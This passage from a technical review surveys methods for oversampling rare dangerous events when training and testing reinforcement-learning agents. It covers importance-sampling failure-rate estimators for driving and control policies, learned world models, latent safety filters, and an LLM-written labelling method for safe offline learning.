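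*VESPA* (2026) instead starts some training runs from counterexamples, which are states that lead to a violation of the safety constraint and that ordinary exploration might never reach. With probability p, a run starts in one of the regions where the method has found counterexamples, and otherwise it starts normally. Each region is equally likely to be chosen, whatever its size. If one region is a hundred times smaller than another, each state in it is a hundred times more likely to be a starting point. This keeps small dangerous regions from being sampled too rarely. The method also discards the network that estimates value and trains a new one, because the old one learned from a different mix of states.

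A program for a card game has to solve a similar problem, but it cannot place itself in an arbitrary position. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) sorts positions into twelve situations, such as the first decision in a boss fight. Half of the training games restart from a stored position, and the program chooses the situation according to where recent games were lost. It counts only losses in games that started normally, because otherwise a situation with many restarts would collect more losses for that reason alone and then receive still more restarts. Within a situation, the program favours positions with an uncertain outcome, so it spends less time on games that are already won or hopeless.

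Each restart takes simulator time that the number of training steps does not include. The program stores the moves that led to a position and has to replay them all to get back there, but the agent learns nothing from the replayed moves. Restarting a game near its end can therefore take almost as much simulation as playing it from the beginning, so a fair comparison has to count simulator time as well as training steps.

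*Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) comes closer to the test missing from the reconnaissance experiments, because it compares several ways of choosing starting states within a fixed training budget. One uses a measure of "state safety" meant to lead the agent to the states that matter most for the task. Another draws evenly from recorded demonstrations, and a third favours states near the goal at first and spreads out later. The second and third were far slower and did not produce good policies within the budget, so varying the starting states was not enough by itself.

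A fixed choice based on state safety also worked well at first, but the policy became less robust as training continued. RARE's repeated tests are meant to avoid this problem, because the states worth practising change as the agent improves. The study measured learning speed and robustness, not how often rare catastrophes occurred, so it does not show how much less simulation a threat function would need if training episodes started in dangerous states.

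## From 2018: measuring how often a trained policy fails

Engineers can oversample dangerous events to test a finished policy as well as to train one. A finished policy no longer changes, so the simulator doesn't have to adapt to it, but a good policy fails so rarely that ordinary test runs reveal very little. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues warn that ordinary testing can miss failures entirely, sometimes even when it uses as much computation as training did, and that an unsafe agent can go into use as a result.

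Finding a failure is different from measuring how often failures occur. A search can stop at the first crash, and it may distort the simulator in any way that produces one. If a search finds 300 crashes in 1,000 runs, the engineer knows that the policy can crash, but not whether it will crash once a week or once a century. To estimate the rate, the engineer also has to count the runs without a crash and multiply each crash by its importance weight.

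In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) distinguish both tasks from verification, which proves that a system cannot fail but requires a formal model of it. They note that showing that failures exist is trivial for a car in city traffic. It is more useful to know how often failures happen and which kinds are most likely.

### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

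An engineer needs examples of a policy's failures to concentrate tests on the conditions in which it fails, but a good policy rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore take examples from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which failed more often. They train a neural network on these examples to estimate f(x), the probability of failure when a run starts under conditions x. DeepMind (2019), the laboratory behind the work, calls this network an "adversarial value function".

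To search for a failure, the program runs the final agent under the conditions x with the highest predicted risk f(x). To estimate the failure rate, it draws conditions from a proposal distribution q that favours high predicted risk, and weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p is the natural probability of the conditions. Chance still affects each run once the conditions are set, so the best q is proportional to p(x)√f(x). Conditions in which the policy fails once in 100 runs should therefore be oversampled ten times as much as those in which it fails once in 10,000, not 100 times as much.

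The predicted risks come from weaker agents, so they are too high for the final agent. If they are all too high by the same factor, q stays the same. If some are further off than others, the test needs more runs, but the weights still make the estimate correct on average. Lipton and colleagues' danger store also contained outdated failures, which could make the agent itself too fearful, whereas here outdated failures only waste test runs.

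DeepMind reported that its testing methods could find failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to uncover or missed entirely.

A predictor usually helps less with estimating the failure rate than with finding a failure, because an estimate has to cover every condition that contributes noticeably to the rate, while a search needs only one bad condition. Suppose a policy fails in one run in 10,000. Half of its failures occur in a tight corner that contains a thousandth of all starting positions, and it fails in 5% of runs there. The other half are spread evenly over the remaining positions, and nothing predicts them. A search that starts in the corner needs about 20 runs to find a failure, instead of 10,000. But even the best proposal cuts the runs needed for an estimate by slightly less than half, because it can't make the scattered failures easier to find.

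The predictor can also miss failures, because the final agent may fail in ways that earlier versions never did. Early versions of a robot might bump into things because they steer badly, while the finished robot steers well but drives too fast to stop. The tests would then focus on the wrong situations. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain tests in parallel. If these take half of the budget, finding a failure takes at most about twice as long as with plain testing alone, however bad the predictor is.

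In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) also reuse knowledge from earlier tests. Their testing program learns how much to rely on each previous system and how to translate that system's states and actions into those of the new one. In grid worlds and driving scenarios, reusing this knowledge reduced the training the program needed, and it could help even when the systems failed in substantially different ways.

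### Changing the odds during a run

The predictor of Uesato and colleagues uses only the conditions in which a run starts. Many accidents develop later, such as when another car speeds up and then fails to give way. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the environment as an opponent that acts at every step. Pinto and colleagues' adversary also acted at every step, but its purpose was to train a robot. In the 2021 paper's method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), every action of the opponent has a natural probability, so importance weights can recover the natural failure rate.

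APE estimates v(s), the probability of failure from state s. After every step, it updates this estimate and the simulator's odds with two formulas adapted from the 2006 scheme by Ahamed and colleagues. That scheme required the engineer to know and control the probability of every move between states. APE only requires this for the other car's actions, not for how the simulator turns those actions into the next state.

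For problems with too many states for a table, Xu and colleagues estimate v(s) with a *Gaussian process*, which interpolates between stored examples and needs relatively few of them. They draw the environment's actions from a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into draws from a complicated distribution. It can also calculate each draw's probability, which is needed for the importance weight. The convergence proof covers only the version with a table.

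In a small grid with moving lava, the trained agent failed in about four runs in 1,000. Plain testing took 19,306 runs to converge on this estimate, and APE took 552. APE needed 35 times fewer runs but only 9 times fewer simulated steps, because its runs were longer.

The harder tests used the version for large problems. In two of them, a car turned left across the path of another car. In the third, a program had to land a spacecraft despite errors in its controls.

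| Test | True failure rate | Average estimate, APE | Average estimate, cross-entropy method | Average estimate, plain testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, frequent crashes | 6.34% | 6.27% | about 0 | 6.57% |
| Landing | 0.130% | 0.128% | 0.013% | 0.138% |
| Left turn, rare crashes | 1.7 in a million | 2.8 in a million | about 0 | 0 |

For the rare crashes, APE needed about 1,000 runs, while plain testing would need 1.76 million for a 95% chance of encountering at least one crash. However, APE's average estimate over five repeats was 64% too high, and the spread between repeats was larger than the true rate. Its simulator started with a wider range of behaviour for the other car, because the natural odds would have produced no crashes to learn from.

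The published spreads may be wrong. Three of them equal the average estimate to the last digit, and one overall error is smaller than the bias it is supposed to include, which is impossible. The results support using APE to estimate the order of magnitude of a crash rate, but they don't establish how precise its estimates are.

They also show why a single error score can mislead. Plain testing never produced one of the rare crashes, so it estimated their probability as zero every time. It still scored better than APE (1.7 millionths versus 3.1 millionths) because the score treats overestimates and underestimates alike. An engineer who relied on the estimate of zero might put an unsafe car on the road.

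### A pendulum that can fall two ways

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the cross-entropy method to sequences of decisions. The extended method learns odds that depend on the current state, rather than one set of odds for a whole run as in the basic method. The simulator can then, for example, push a pendulum harder when it is already leaning.

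Their first estimator adjusts the proposal's parameters θ after each batch of N runs:

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ 1[failure] · w(τ) · Σ ∇ log q_θ(z|s)

The first sum is over all runs τ, and 1[failure] is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The run's importance weight is w(τ), and the last sum is over its steps, where z is the disturbance applied in state s. Each failure therefore makes the disturbances that led to it more likely, and failures with higher weights have more influence. At first the program also counts near misses as failures, then gradually tightens the definition.

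Their second estimator learns the probability of failure after each possible disturbance in each state and uses these probabilities to approximate the same ideal proposal as the 2006 scheme.

Corso and colleagues tested both on a controller that balances a pendulum for 20 time steps while random forces push it. When the forces can be any size, the pendulum falls in about 2 runs in 100,000. Each method used 50,000 runs per estimate, and plain testing would produce one fall on average in that many runs. The table shows the error as a percentage of the true rate, averaged over ten repeats.

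| Method | 1 proposal | 2 proposals | 4 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain testing | 103% | – | – |
| Cross-entropy, same odds in every state | 52% | 25% | 34% |
| First estimator (policy gradient) | 51% | 10% | 14% |
| Second estimator (value-based) | 56% | 30% | 34% |

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. With a single proposal, the first estimator usually learned to push it only one way, and it underestimated the failure rate by 51% on average. The spread between repeats was only two percentage points, so the estimate looked very precise despite this bias.

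With two proposals, the program assigns each run to the proposal most likely to have produced it and updates each proposal only from its own runs. One then specialises in falls to the left and the other in falls to the right. The program weights each run by its natural probability divided by its average probability under all the proposals, which gives less noisy estimates than using only the proposal that generated the run. The second estimator benefited less, probably because both of its proposals learned from the same stored data and each was trained to cover both sides.

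The "true" rate came from five million plain runs, with about 98 falls, so it has a standard error of about 10%. The test could not have detected any further improvement on the best result. Both estimators failed in early trials when the disturbance at each step had many components, so their success on a pendulum with one force is weak evidence that they would work on a street full of cars.

### Reaching failure in stages

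Sinha and colleagues' neural bridge sampling works in stages, like the cross-entropy method, but it does not need a family of distributions that happens to fit the failures. Let m(x) be the margin by which a run under conditions x avoids failure, with zero or less meaning that it fails. At stage k, the program draws conditions in proportion to

p(x) · exp(−βₖ · max(0, m(x)))

In the first stage, β is zero, so conditions follow their natural distribution. As β rises, safe runs become less likely, especially those with a large safety margin, while the relative likelihoods of different failures stay the same.

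The sum of this expression over all conditions starts at 1 and shrinks towards the failure probability as β grows. The program estimates the ratio of the sum at each stage to the sum at the stage before, multiplies these ratios, and makes a final correction for samples that are still safe. If the failure rate is one in 100,000 and each stage reduces the sum to about a tenth of its previous value, five stages are enough, and the program only has to estimate a ratio of about one in ten at each stage.

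The program creates each stage's samples from those of the previous stage by copying the more dangerous ones and then changing them slightly to restore variety. It estimates the ratios well only if neighbouring stages overlap, so it uses a normalizing flow to make their distributions more alike. In theory, the amount of simulation needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the logarithm of the failure rate. If the failure rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million, plain testing needs 1,000 times as much simulation, while this method needs four times as much. The theory assumes very large samples and enough small changes to reach all the relevant conditions.

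The next table gives typical errors over ten repeats, as percentages of the true rate. *Multilevel splitting* is a simpler staged method that discards every sample below the current level of danger. All the methods were allowed the same number of simulator calls, at most 100,000.

| Test | True failure rate | Plain testing | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
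| Rocket 1 | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 24 in 100,000 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing agent 1 | 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent 2 | 0.95 in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Other researchers had proved that the mountain car's controller would always reach the required score if the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random initial speed, which the proof did not cover, and the controller failed about once in 60,000 runs. The starts that led to failure formed a thin, irregular region, which explains why multilevel splitting did worse than plain testing.

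The two racing agents had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but the first had a catastrophically low score about two and a half times as often. Comparing only the averages would miss this difference. The errors for these agents leave out any bias, because two million plain runs produced too few catastrophes to measure it, about 50 for the first agent and about 19 for the second.

### Altering only the critical steps

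A car may drive for hours between moments when another driver's mistake could cause a crash. A program learning which mistakes are dangerous gets almost no information from the time in between. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng and colleagues tested driving systems using *dense reinforcement learning*, which removes those uneventful steps from the training data.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a version of the method. It classes a state s as critical if

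Σ φ(a|s) Q̄(s,a) > 0

where φ(a|s) is the probability that surrounding traffic makes manoeuvre a, and Q̄(s,a) is the expected crash reward after it, averaged over several estimates. The program starts in critical states, deletes the others from each recorded run, and joins the remaining steps together. It then passes the reward for a crash back along the shortened run. If only 4 of 300 steps are critical, the reward has to travel back through 4 steps instead of 300.

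The same selection can keep importance weights small. If the simulator changes the odds only at critical steps, every other step has a weight of 1. In the earlier example with gusts, 100 steps without a gust had a combined weight of about 34,000. If the simulator changes the odds at only three critical steps, the combined weight is 1.11³, or about 1.4.

When the program wrongly classes a state as uncritical, events in that state keep their natural odds. The weights are still correct, but crashes that begin there stay as rare as in ordinary testing, and a short test will probably miss them. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learning methods can actively expose driving failures. Measuring the failure rate requires more than exposing failures, because the rate also depends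 on crashes that the program did not learn to cause.

### Weighting states instead of whole runs

If the odds have to change at every step, the engineer can instead weight the states that the simulator visits. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, tried this on two queues in series, estimating how often the total number of waiting jobs reaches a threshold in the long run. Their estimate is

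Σ w(xₜ) · 1[xₜ is at or above the threshold] / Σ w(xₜ), with w(x) = π(x)/π̃(x)

where xₜ is the state at step t, π(x) is the share of time that the natural system spends in state x, and π̃(x) is the share in the altered system.

Two runs can reach the same state by very different routes. If the program weights whole runs, these runs get different weights, and the variation grows with the length of the run. Weighting states instead avoids this, because a state has the same weight whichever route led to it. For example, the weight for a robot beside an obstacle doesn't depend on how many gusts of wind there were ten minutes earlier.

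The shares of time are usually unknown, so a neural network has to learn w. It can do so because the correct weights satisfy a balance condition:

w(x′) = average of w(x) · P(x′|x)/Q(x′|x)

P is the natural probability of a move from x to x′, and Q is its probability in the altered system. The average covers the states x from which the altered system arrives at x′. The condition uses only single-step ratios, so there is no need to multiply ratios over the whole run, but the engineer must still know the natural probability of each step.

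Zhao and Chen compared whole-run weights with state weights, using about 100,000 simulated steps per estimate and 500 repeats. The ranges cover three altered systems. In the busiest, the total is at least 16 about 35% of the time, compared with once in two billion steps in the unaltered system.

| Threshold | True probability | Error, whole-run weights | Error, learned state weights | Error, exact state weights |
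|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 57% | 19–33% | 15–17% |
| 18 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 186% | 23–31% | 16–20% |
| 20 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 324% | 45–47% | 17–26% |

The program checks the balance condition with *kernels*, functions that measure how similar two states are, and the learned weights worked only with suitable kernels. The network did not learn the correct weights without the linear kernel, but using that kernel alone gave larger errors than whole-run weights did. Zhao and Chen suspect, but have not proved, that the linear kernel captures how the weights behave for very long queues. They could recognise the bad results because these queues have a known formula. A robot simulator has no such formula, so an engineer might not notice that the network had learned the wrong weights.

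### Accidents that the simulator leaves out

All these estimators can miss a kind of accident and still look precise. In the left-turn test with frequent crashes, the cross-entropy method produced a higher share of crashes than APE, yet it estimated a crash rate of almost zero. The true rate was 6.3%, so 50 ordinary runs would probably have included about three crashes. Xu and colleagues suspect the method concentrated on only some of the ways to crash.

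Suppose a car crashes in one run in 10,000 because another car brakes, and in three runs in 10,000 because a pedestrian steps out. The simulator has learned to make braking crashes common, but it produces a pedestrian crash only once in a million runs. A test of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no pedestrian crash. In that case, the estimated crash rate is about 0.0001 instead of 0.0004, with a small standard error. Thousands more runs would usually shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate. If a pedestrian crash does occur, its weight is 300, which raises the estimate to about 0.03, 75 times too high. The estimate is correct on average because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

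The standard protection is *defensive sampling*, in which a fixed share of the runs keep their natural odds. If this share is 10% and the program calculates weights from the whole mixture, no weight can exceed 10, so a pedestrian crash can no longer raise the estimate to 0.03. But the test contains only 1,000 natural runs, and there is still a 74% chance that none of them includes a pedestrian crash.

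The natural runs limit how common an undiscovered kind of accident can be. If 1,000 natural runs produce no such accident, its rate could still be as high as 0.003, by the 3/n rule. Oversampling saves time only on accidents that the simulator has learned to produce, so ruling out an unknown kind that happens once in a million runs would still take three million natural runs.

Corso and colleagues write that defensive sampling did not improve their pendulum estimates. In one sentence of their appendix they write that it did, but the two reasons they give there explain why it would not help: the natural runs never included a fall, and the proposals were already close enough to the natural odds that the weights needed no limit. The word "not" is probably missing from that sentence.

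Using several proposals worked better, but only because there were two kinds of fall and the proposals found both. Repeated tests can agree closely and still be wrong. With a single proposal, all ten repeats estimated about half the true rate, because each found only falls to the left or only falls to the right, and either kind alone gives the same estimate.

Another common check, whether the importance weights average 1, doesn't work well for failure rates. The weights should average 1 when the proposal covers everything that can happen, but the ideal proposal for estimating a crash rate leaves out all the safe runs. Its average weight is far below 1 even when nothing is wrong, so a low average doesn't show whether the proposal is missing safe runs or crashes.

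A more useful test is to collect known crashes from weaker agents, a separate search and ordinary runs, and calculate how likely each one is in the altered simulator. If a crash is less likely there than under natural conditions, the proposal covers it poorly, and the engineer can add another proposal for it before starting the estimate.

None of this helps with accidents that the simulator cannot produce. Sinha and colleagues assume that the distribution of natural conditions is known, and they warn that overconfidence could result if it differs from reality. They suggest monitoring for conditions unlike those in the simulator while the system is in use, or calculating the highest failure rate over a range of plausible distributions.

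## 2019–2026: generating danger with learned world models

When no accurate simulator exists, researchers can use a learned world model instead. For example, nobody has written a simulator that accurately predicts how sweets slide out of an opened bag when a robot lifts it by the wrong end. A world model is trained on recordings of the real world to predict the next state, or the next camera image, from the current one and the robot's action, so it can also generate dangerous situations.

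But recordings contain few accidents, so the model is least reliable at simulating the events engineers most need it to simulate. If a robot crashes in one run in a thousand, 10,000 recorded runs contain about ten crashes, and the network has to learn from those ten how every kind of crash unfolds. Engineers also don't know how likely a generated accident is in reality, so they cannot calculate an importance weight for it.

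### Asking a person about hypothetical accidents

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, used a world model to find out what a person considers dangerous. Their method, ReQueST, is for tasks where nobody has written down the rewards or the unsafe states, but a person recognises both on sight. It works as follows:

1. The program records an agent that acts at random and trains a world model on the recordings.
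2. It uses the model to generate short hypothetical runs, called queries.
3. A person labels each step of a query as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward, so the predictions also give an expected reward for any step.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with the predictions. A planner then uses the world model and the predicted rewards to choose actions in the real environment.

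To generate a query, the program searches for the run τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability of the run according to the world model and J(τ) measures how useful its labels would be. A large λ keeps queries realistic, while λ = 0 ignores realism. In each round, the program generates one query for each of four versions of J:

- The highest predicted reward brings up behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good.
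- The lowest predicted reward produces more examples of unsafe states.
- The greatest disagreement between the four networks produces steps that they cannot yet classify.
- The greatest difference from earlier queries adds variety.

As with start-state sampling, the labels need no importance weights, because driving off the road is unsafe whether it happens every day or never.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal near one corner of a square map and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started in the goal's corner, where ordinary exploration almost never led to the trap, and it was then tested starting from the trap's corner. ReQueST classified every unsafe state correctly without visiting any of them in training, and its agent never entered the trap. The competing programs could get feedback only on states they had reached. They identified none of the unsafe states,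 and their agents failed in 75% of test runs.

This result is weak evidence about learned world models, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement for this task by hand. Each query was a single jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map, with λ = 0. The agent can move at most 0.01 units per step on a map one unit wide, so it could not have reached the trap in one step. In effect, the program chose points on the map, and a simulated user labeled which were dangerous.

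The video game Car Racing was a better test, because there the program learned to predict images of the track from recordings. Realistic queries worked best, since unrealistic ones were hard to interpret. Leaving out the queries with the lowest predicted reward hurt the results most, because the car seldom went off the road in the ways these queries showed. Oversampling danger therefore contributed to the result, though the users were again simulated and each experiment had only three training runs.

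The emphasis on unusual situations also had a drawback. When Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on the map task and a digit-recognition task under the same conditions as in training, it did no better than the competing programs, and sometimes did worse.

### Recordings made by careful people

A randomly acting agent can have real accidents while it makes the recordings. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues had people make the recordings instead. The "real" environment was a computer simulation in which an agent with a first-person view had to eat three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors explored it for eight hours each and produced 15,000 runs, or about ten million frames.

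Contractors then spent another ten hours watching short clips generated by the world model. They drew a curve for each clip showing how good the situation was at each moment, with negative values near the edge. The first 500 clips came from random actions. For another 200, the program searched for actions with the highest or lowest predicted reward.

The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard reinforcement learning program, counting the contractors' own falls. The contractors caused most of these falls, and the agent made very few errors.

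Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording with a fall, retrained the world model and collected new curves. The agent was about as safe as before, probably because people gave low ratings to positions near the edge, which appear often in careful recordings. The planner could then turn back before it reached the part of the environment that the model could not predict. This works for a cliff, which is visible in advance, but would not work for a steering motor that seizes without warning.

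The comparison does not isolate the effect of the world model. The standard program lost one point for a fall and gained one for an apple. Larger penalties stopped it from learning. ReQueST had detailed human ratings at every moment and a hand-written bonus of 100 points for eating an apple. ReQueST also needed 170 hours of human work to learn one small platform.

### Predicting when a failure is unavoidable

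*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced a *latent safety filter*, which detects when a robot is about to make a failure unavoidable and overrides it in time. For example, if a robot jerks an opened bag of sweets upwards by its closed end, a spill may be unavoidable before any sweets fall out.

An encoder network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z. A second network predicts the next latent state z′ for each possible action a. A third, trained on images that people have labelled, produces a score ℓ(z) that is negative when a failure is visible. The program combines them in the formula

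V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)]}

V is negative if a failure is already visible or if even the best action leads to one. The formula comes from *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method in control theory that normally requires the equations of motion. Here the program learns to approximate V from runs generated by the world model.

When a person or a policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If V at that state exceeds a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it takes the action the filter rates as safest.

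The threat function from the reconnaissance method is an average, so it depends on how likely each event is. V mainly shows whether the robot can still avoid failure if it acts as well as possible. A filter must therefore predict the results of actions correctly, but it depends much less on how often failures occur.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car for which they could calculate the exact answer. The filter, using only images and the car's heading, avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states where one was avoidable. A similar program given the true position and equations of motion avoided a collision from 246.

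In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one run known to end in failure, V became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The failure classifier by itself did not react until step 28, after they had fallen.

| Safety method | Picked up the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
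|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Filter with a 10% risk limit | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Filter with a 5% risk limit | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filters with a risk limit estimate each action's probability of failure and block actions above the limit. They used the same world model as the latent safety filter. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the difference between 28% and 20% is only four runs and could be chance. But the stricter risk limit made the robot give up far more often.

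For the test with real sweets, the world model learned from 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted a bag of Skittles without spilling any, and in the other 150 it spilled some of the sweets. The researchers had therefore oversampled the dangerous event in the real world before the model generated any examples of it, which is acceptable with spilled sweets but not with car crashes.

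One policy had learned to lift the bag by the closed end. Without the filter, it spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled them in 4 of 15, and in three of those it spilled only one. The filter did not hinder a better policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

### Escapes that exist only in the model

All the Skittles recordings showed red bags on a wooden table. The filter still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed with the stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&M's. With the classic M&M's, it began to override the robot before the spill but could not prevent it.

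Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the prediction network had learned only how Skittles bags move. A world model can therefore handle a new object's appearance correctly and still get its physics wrong, so realistic images are not evidence that a generated accident would happen as shown.

Gaps in the recordings can make a filter either too cautious or not cautious enough. When the recordings of the simulated car contained no right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example of the opposite error in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their recordings never showed the car entering one of two danger zones, and the model predicted that a car in that zone would vanish and reappear somewhere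 safe.

The formula for V makes this worse because it uses the action with the best predicted result, and an action can look best because the model predicted its result wrongly. Suppose all 20 of a robot's possible actions end in a crash, and the model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly predicting an escape for each. There is then a 64% chance that at least one action looks safe. A planner that searches a world model for high rewards has the same problem.

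Seo and colleagues therefore treat unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure their disagreement, u. The safety score becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive constant. The score is negative if the failure is visible or if the networks disagree too much. Their measure leaves out randomness that all the networks predict alike, since otherwise the filter would block actions just because their results depend on chance.

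Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε using recordings held out of training, so that a chosen share of familiar movements, such as 95%, stays below it. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the filter will catch a given share of unfamiliar dangers, because the recordings contain none to test it on. The researchers report that the filter reliably steered robots away from both known and unseen failures in simulation and on a real arm. One task was Jenga, where most of the ways the tower can fall never appeared in training.

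A fixed threshold does not adjust when the model becomes less accurate during use. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. It computes a range of plausible latent states from recent errors and uses the lowest V in that range. The filter becomes more conservative as errors grow, but it can respond only after observing an error, which may be too late if the first error causes an accident.

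Neither method helps if the encoder has already discarded the information that matters. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that an encoder can predict the next latent state well while leaving out features essential for control. If a firmly closed bag and a loosely closed one have the same latent state, for example, the filter has to treat them alike, so it must either block a safe lift or allow a dangerous one. A proof that the robot is safe in the latent space therefore does not automatically apply to the real robot.

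### Written rules in place of recorded accidents

The Skittles filter needed recordings of failures, which are not available for many robots because an operator steps in before anything goes wrong. The last recorded state then looks safe, although the robot may have been moving too fast to stop. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, try to supply the missing danger from a written description. Their method, PROCO, has these steps:

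1. A large language model reads a description of the task and its safety rule, and writes a short program that labels any state as safe or unsafe. Its instructions tell it to be somewhat stricter than the rule.
2. The labelling program has to flag all of 100 known unsafe examples and between 10% and 30% of the safe recordings. If it does not, the language model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times.
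3. Several neural networks learn from the safe recordings to predict the next state.
4. Starting from recorded states, PROCO adds random noise to the policy's actions, predicts what follows and keeps only the results that count as unsafe.
5. It uses these results and the recordings to learn which states lead unavoidably to danger, with a reachability formula like that of the latent safety filter.
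6. An existing learning method trains the policy on the original recordings and uses the danger estimates to keep it away from those states.

In one task, the written rule classed a robot within 0.3 metres of a hazard as unsafe. The language model's first program used this distance and flagged only 2% of the safe recordings. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 metres, which brought the share into the required range. The programs also widened the margin around pillars.

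Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods and tested them on 17 simulated robot tasks. In 12, a robot had to find its way past hazards, and in the other five it had to stay below a speed limit. The policies learned only from safe recordings.

| Method | Average cost without PROCO | Average cost with PROCO | Tasks within the limit, without | Tasks within the limit, with | Average reward without PROCO | Average reward with PROCO |
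|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The costs are totals per run divided by ten, and a policy counts as safe if its cost is at most 1. If each unsafe step adds one unit of cost, as the paper defines it, a "safe" policy can spend ten steps of every run in unsafe states, although the stated aim is zero. The paper doesn't report violation rates, so an average cost of 0.6 could mean six unsafe steps in every run or 60 in one run out of ten.

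Xue and colleagues report safety improvements of 427% to 1,011%, calculated as the reduction in cost divided by the cost limit. As a percentage of the original cost, the reductions are 79% to 94%, which is still large.

The policies' average reward also fell, by half with LSPC and by more than 70% with the other two methods. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest in the recordings and 1 is the highest. In the two tasks where a car has to press buttons, FISOR with PROCO scored −0.03 and 0.00, so part of its safety there may come from doing very little.

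PROCO's selection of generated data may contribute to this. With the setting used for the 12 navigation tasks, and scores of −1 for safe actions and 1 for unsafe ones, PROCO treats a state as lost if more than 90% of the actions in the data for that state lead to danger. Suppose half of the possible actions from some state are safe. If PROCO simulates 20 actions, it keeps the ten or so that lead to danger and discards the rest. With one safe action from the recordings, ten of the 11 actions in the data are dangerous, or 91%. If training gives them equal influence, PROCO treats the state as lost. Lipton and colleagues' balanced batches exaggerated danger for a similar reason.

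### When the rule or the model is wrong

Further tests on FISOR with PROCO changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| No generated data, only new labels for the recordings | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| Generated data, but no new labels for the recordings | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| Labelling program no stricter than the written rule | 1.51 | 0.17 |
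| No checks on the labelling program | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| Predictions two steps ahead | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Predictions five steps ahead | 4.41 | 0.15 |

Without generated danger, the stricter labels reduced the cost from 10.70 to 1.27. The written rule therefore accounts for much of the improvement, and the world model adds a smaller reduction.

The full method predicts only one step ahead. Predicting five steps made the policies far less safe in the navigation tasks, where the world model was less accurate, but not in the speed-limit tasks. Errors build up with each predicted step, so a learned model may be useful for showing what happens just before an accident but not for generating a whole one. The stricter labels move the boundary of danger closer to the recorded states, so one step is enough to reach it.

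A labelling program that was too lenient did the most harm in certain tasks. When the language model was not instructed to be strict, the cost rose from 0.04 to 3.00 in a task where a car pushes a box past hazards. The average cost also varied with the choice of language model, from 0.60 with GPT o4-mini and 0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.97 with DeepSeek R1.

The checks can only catch mistakes that show up in the available data. If neither the written rule nor the 100 unsafe examples cover a danger, a labelling program that ignores it can pass. The tested version needed these examples, so it did not work entirely without recorded violations. The program must also be able to calculate the danger from the robot's measurements, which rules out tasks where the only input is a camera image.

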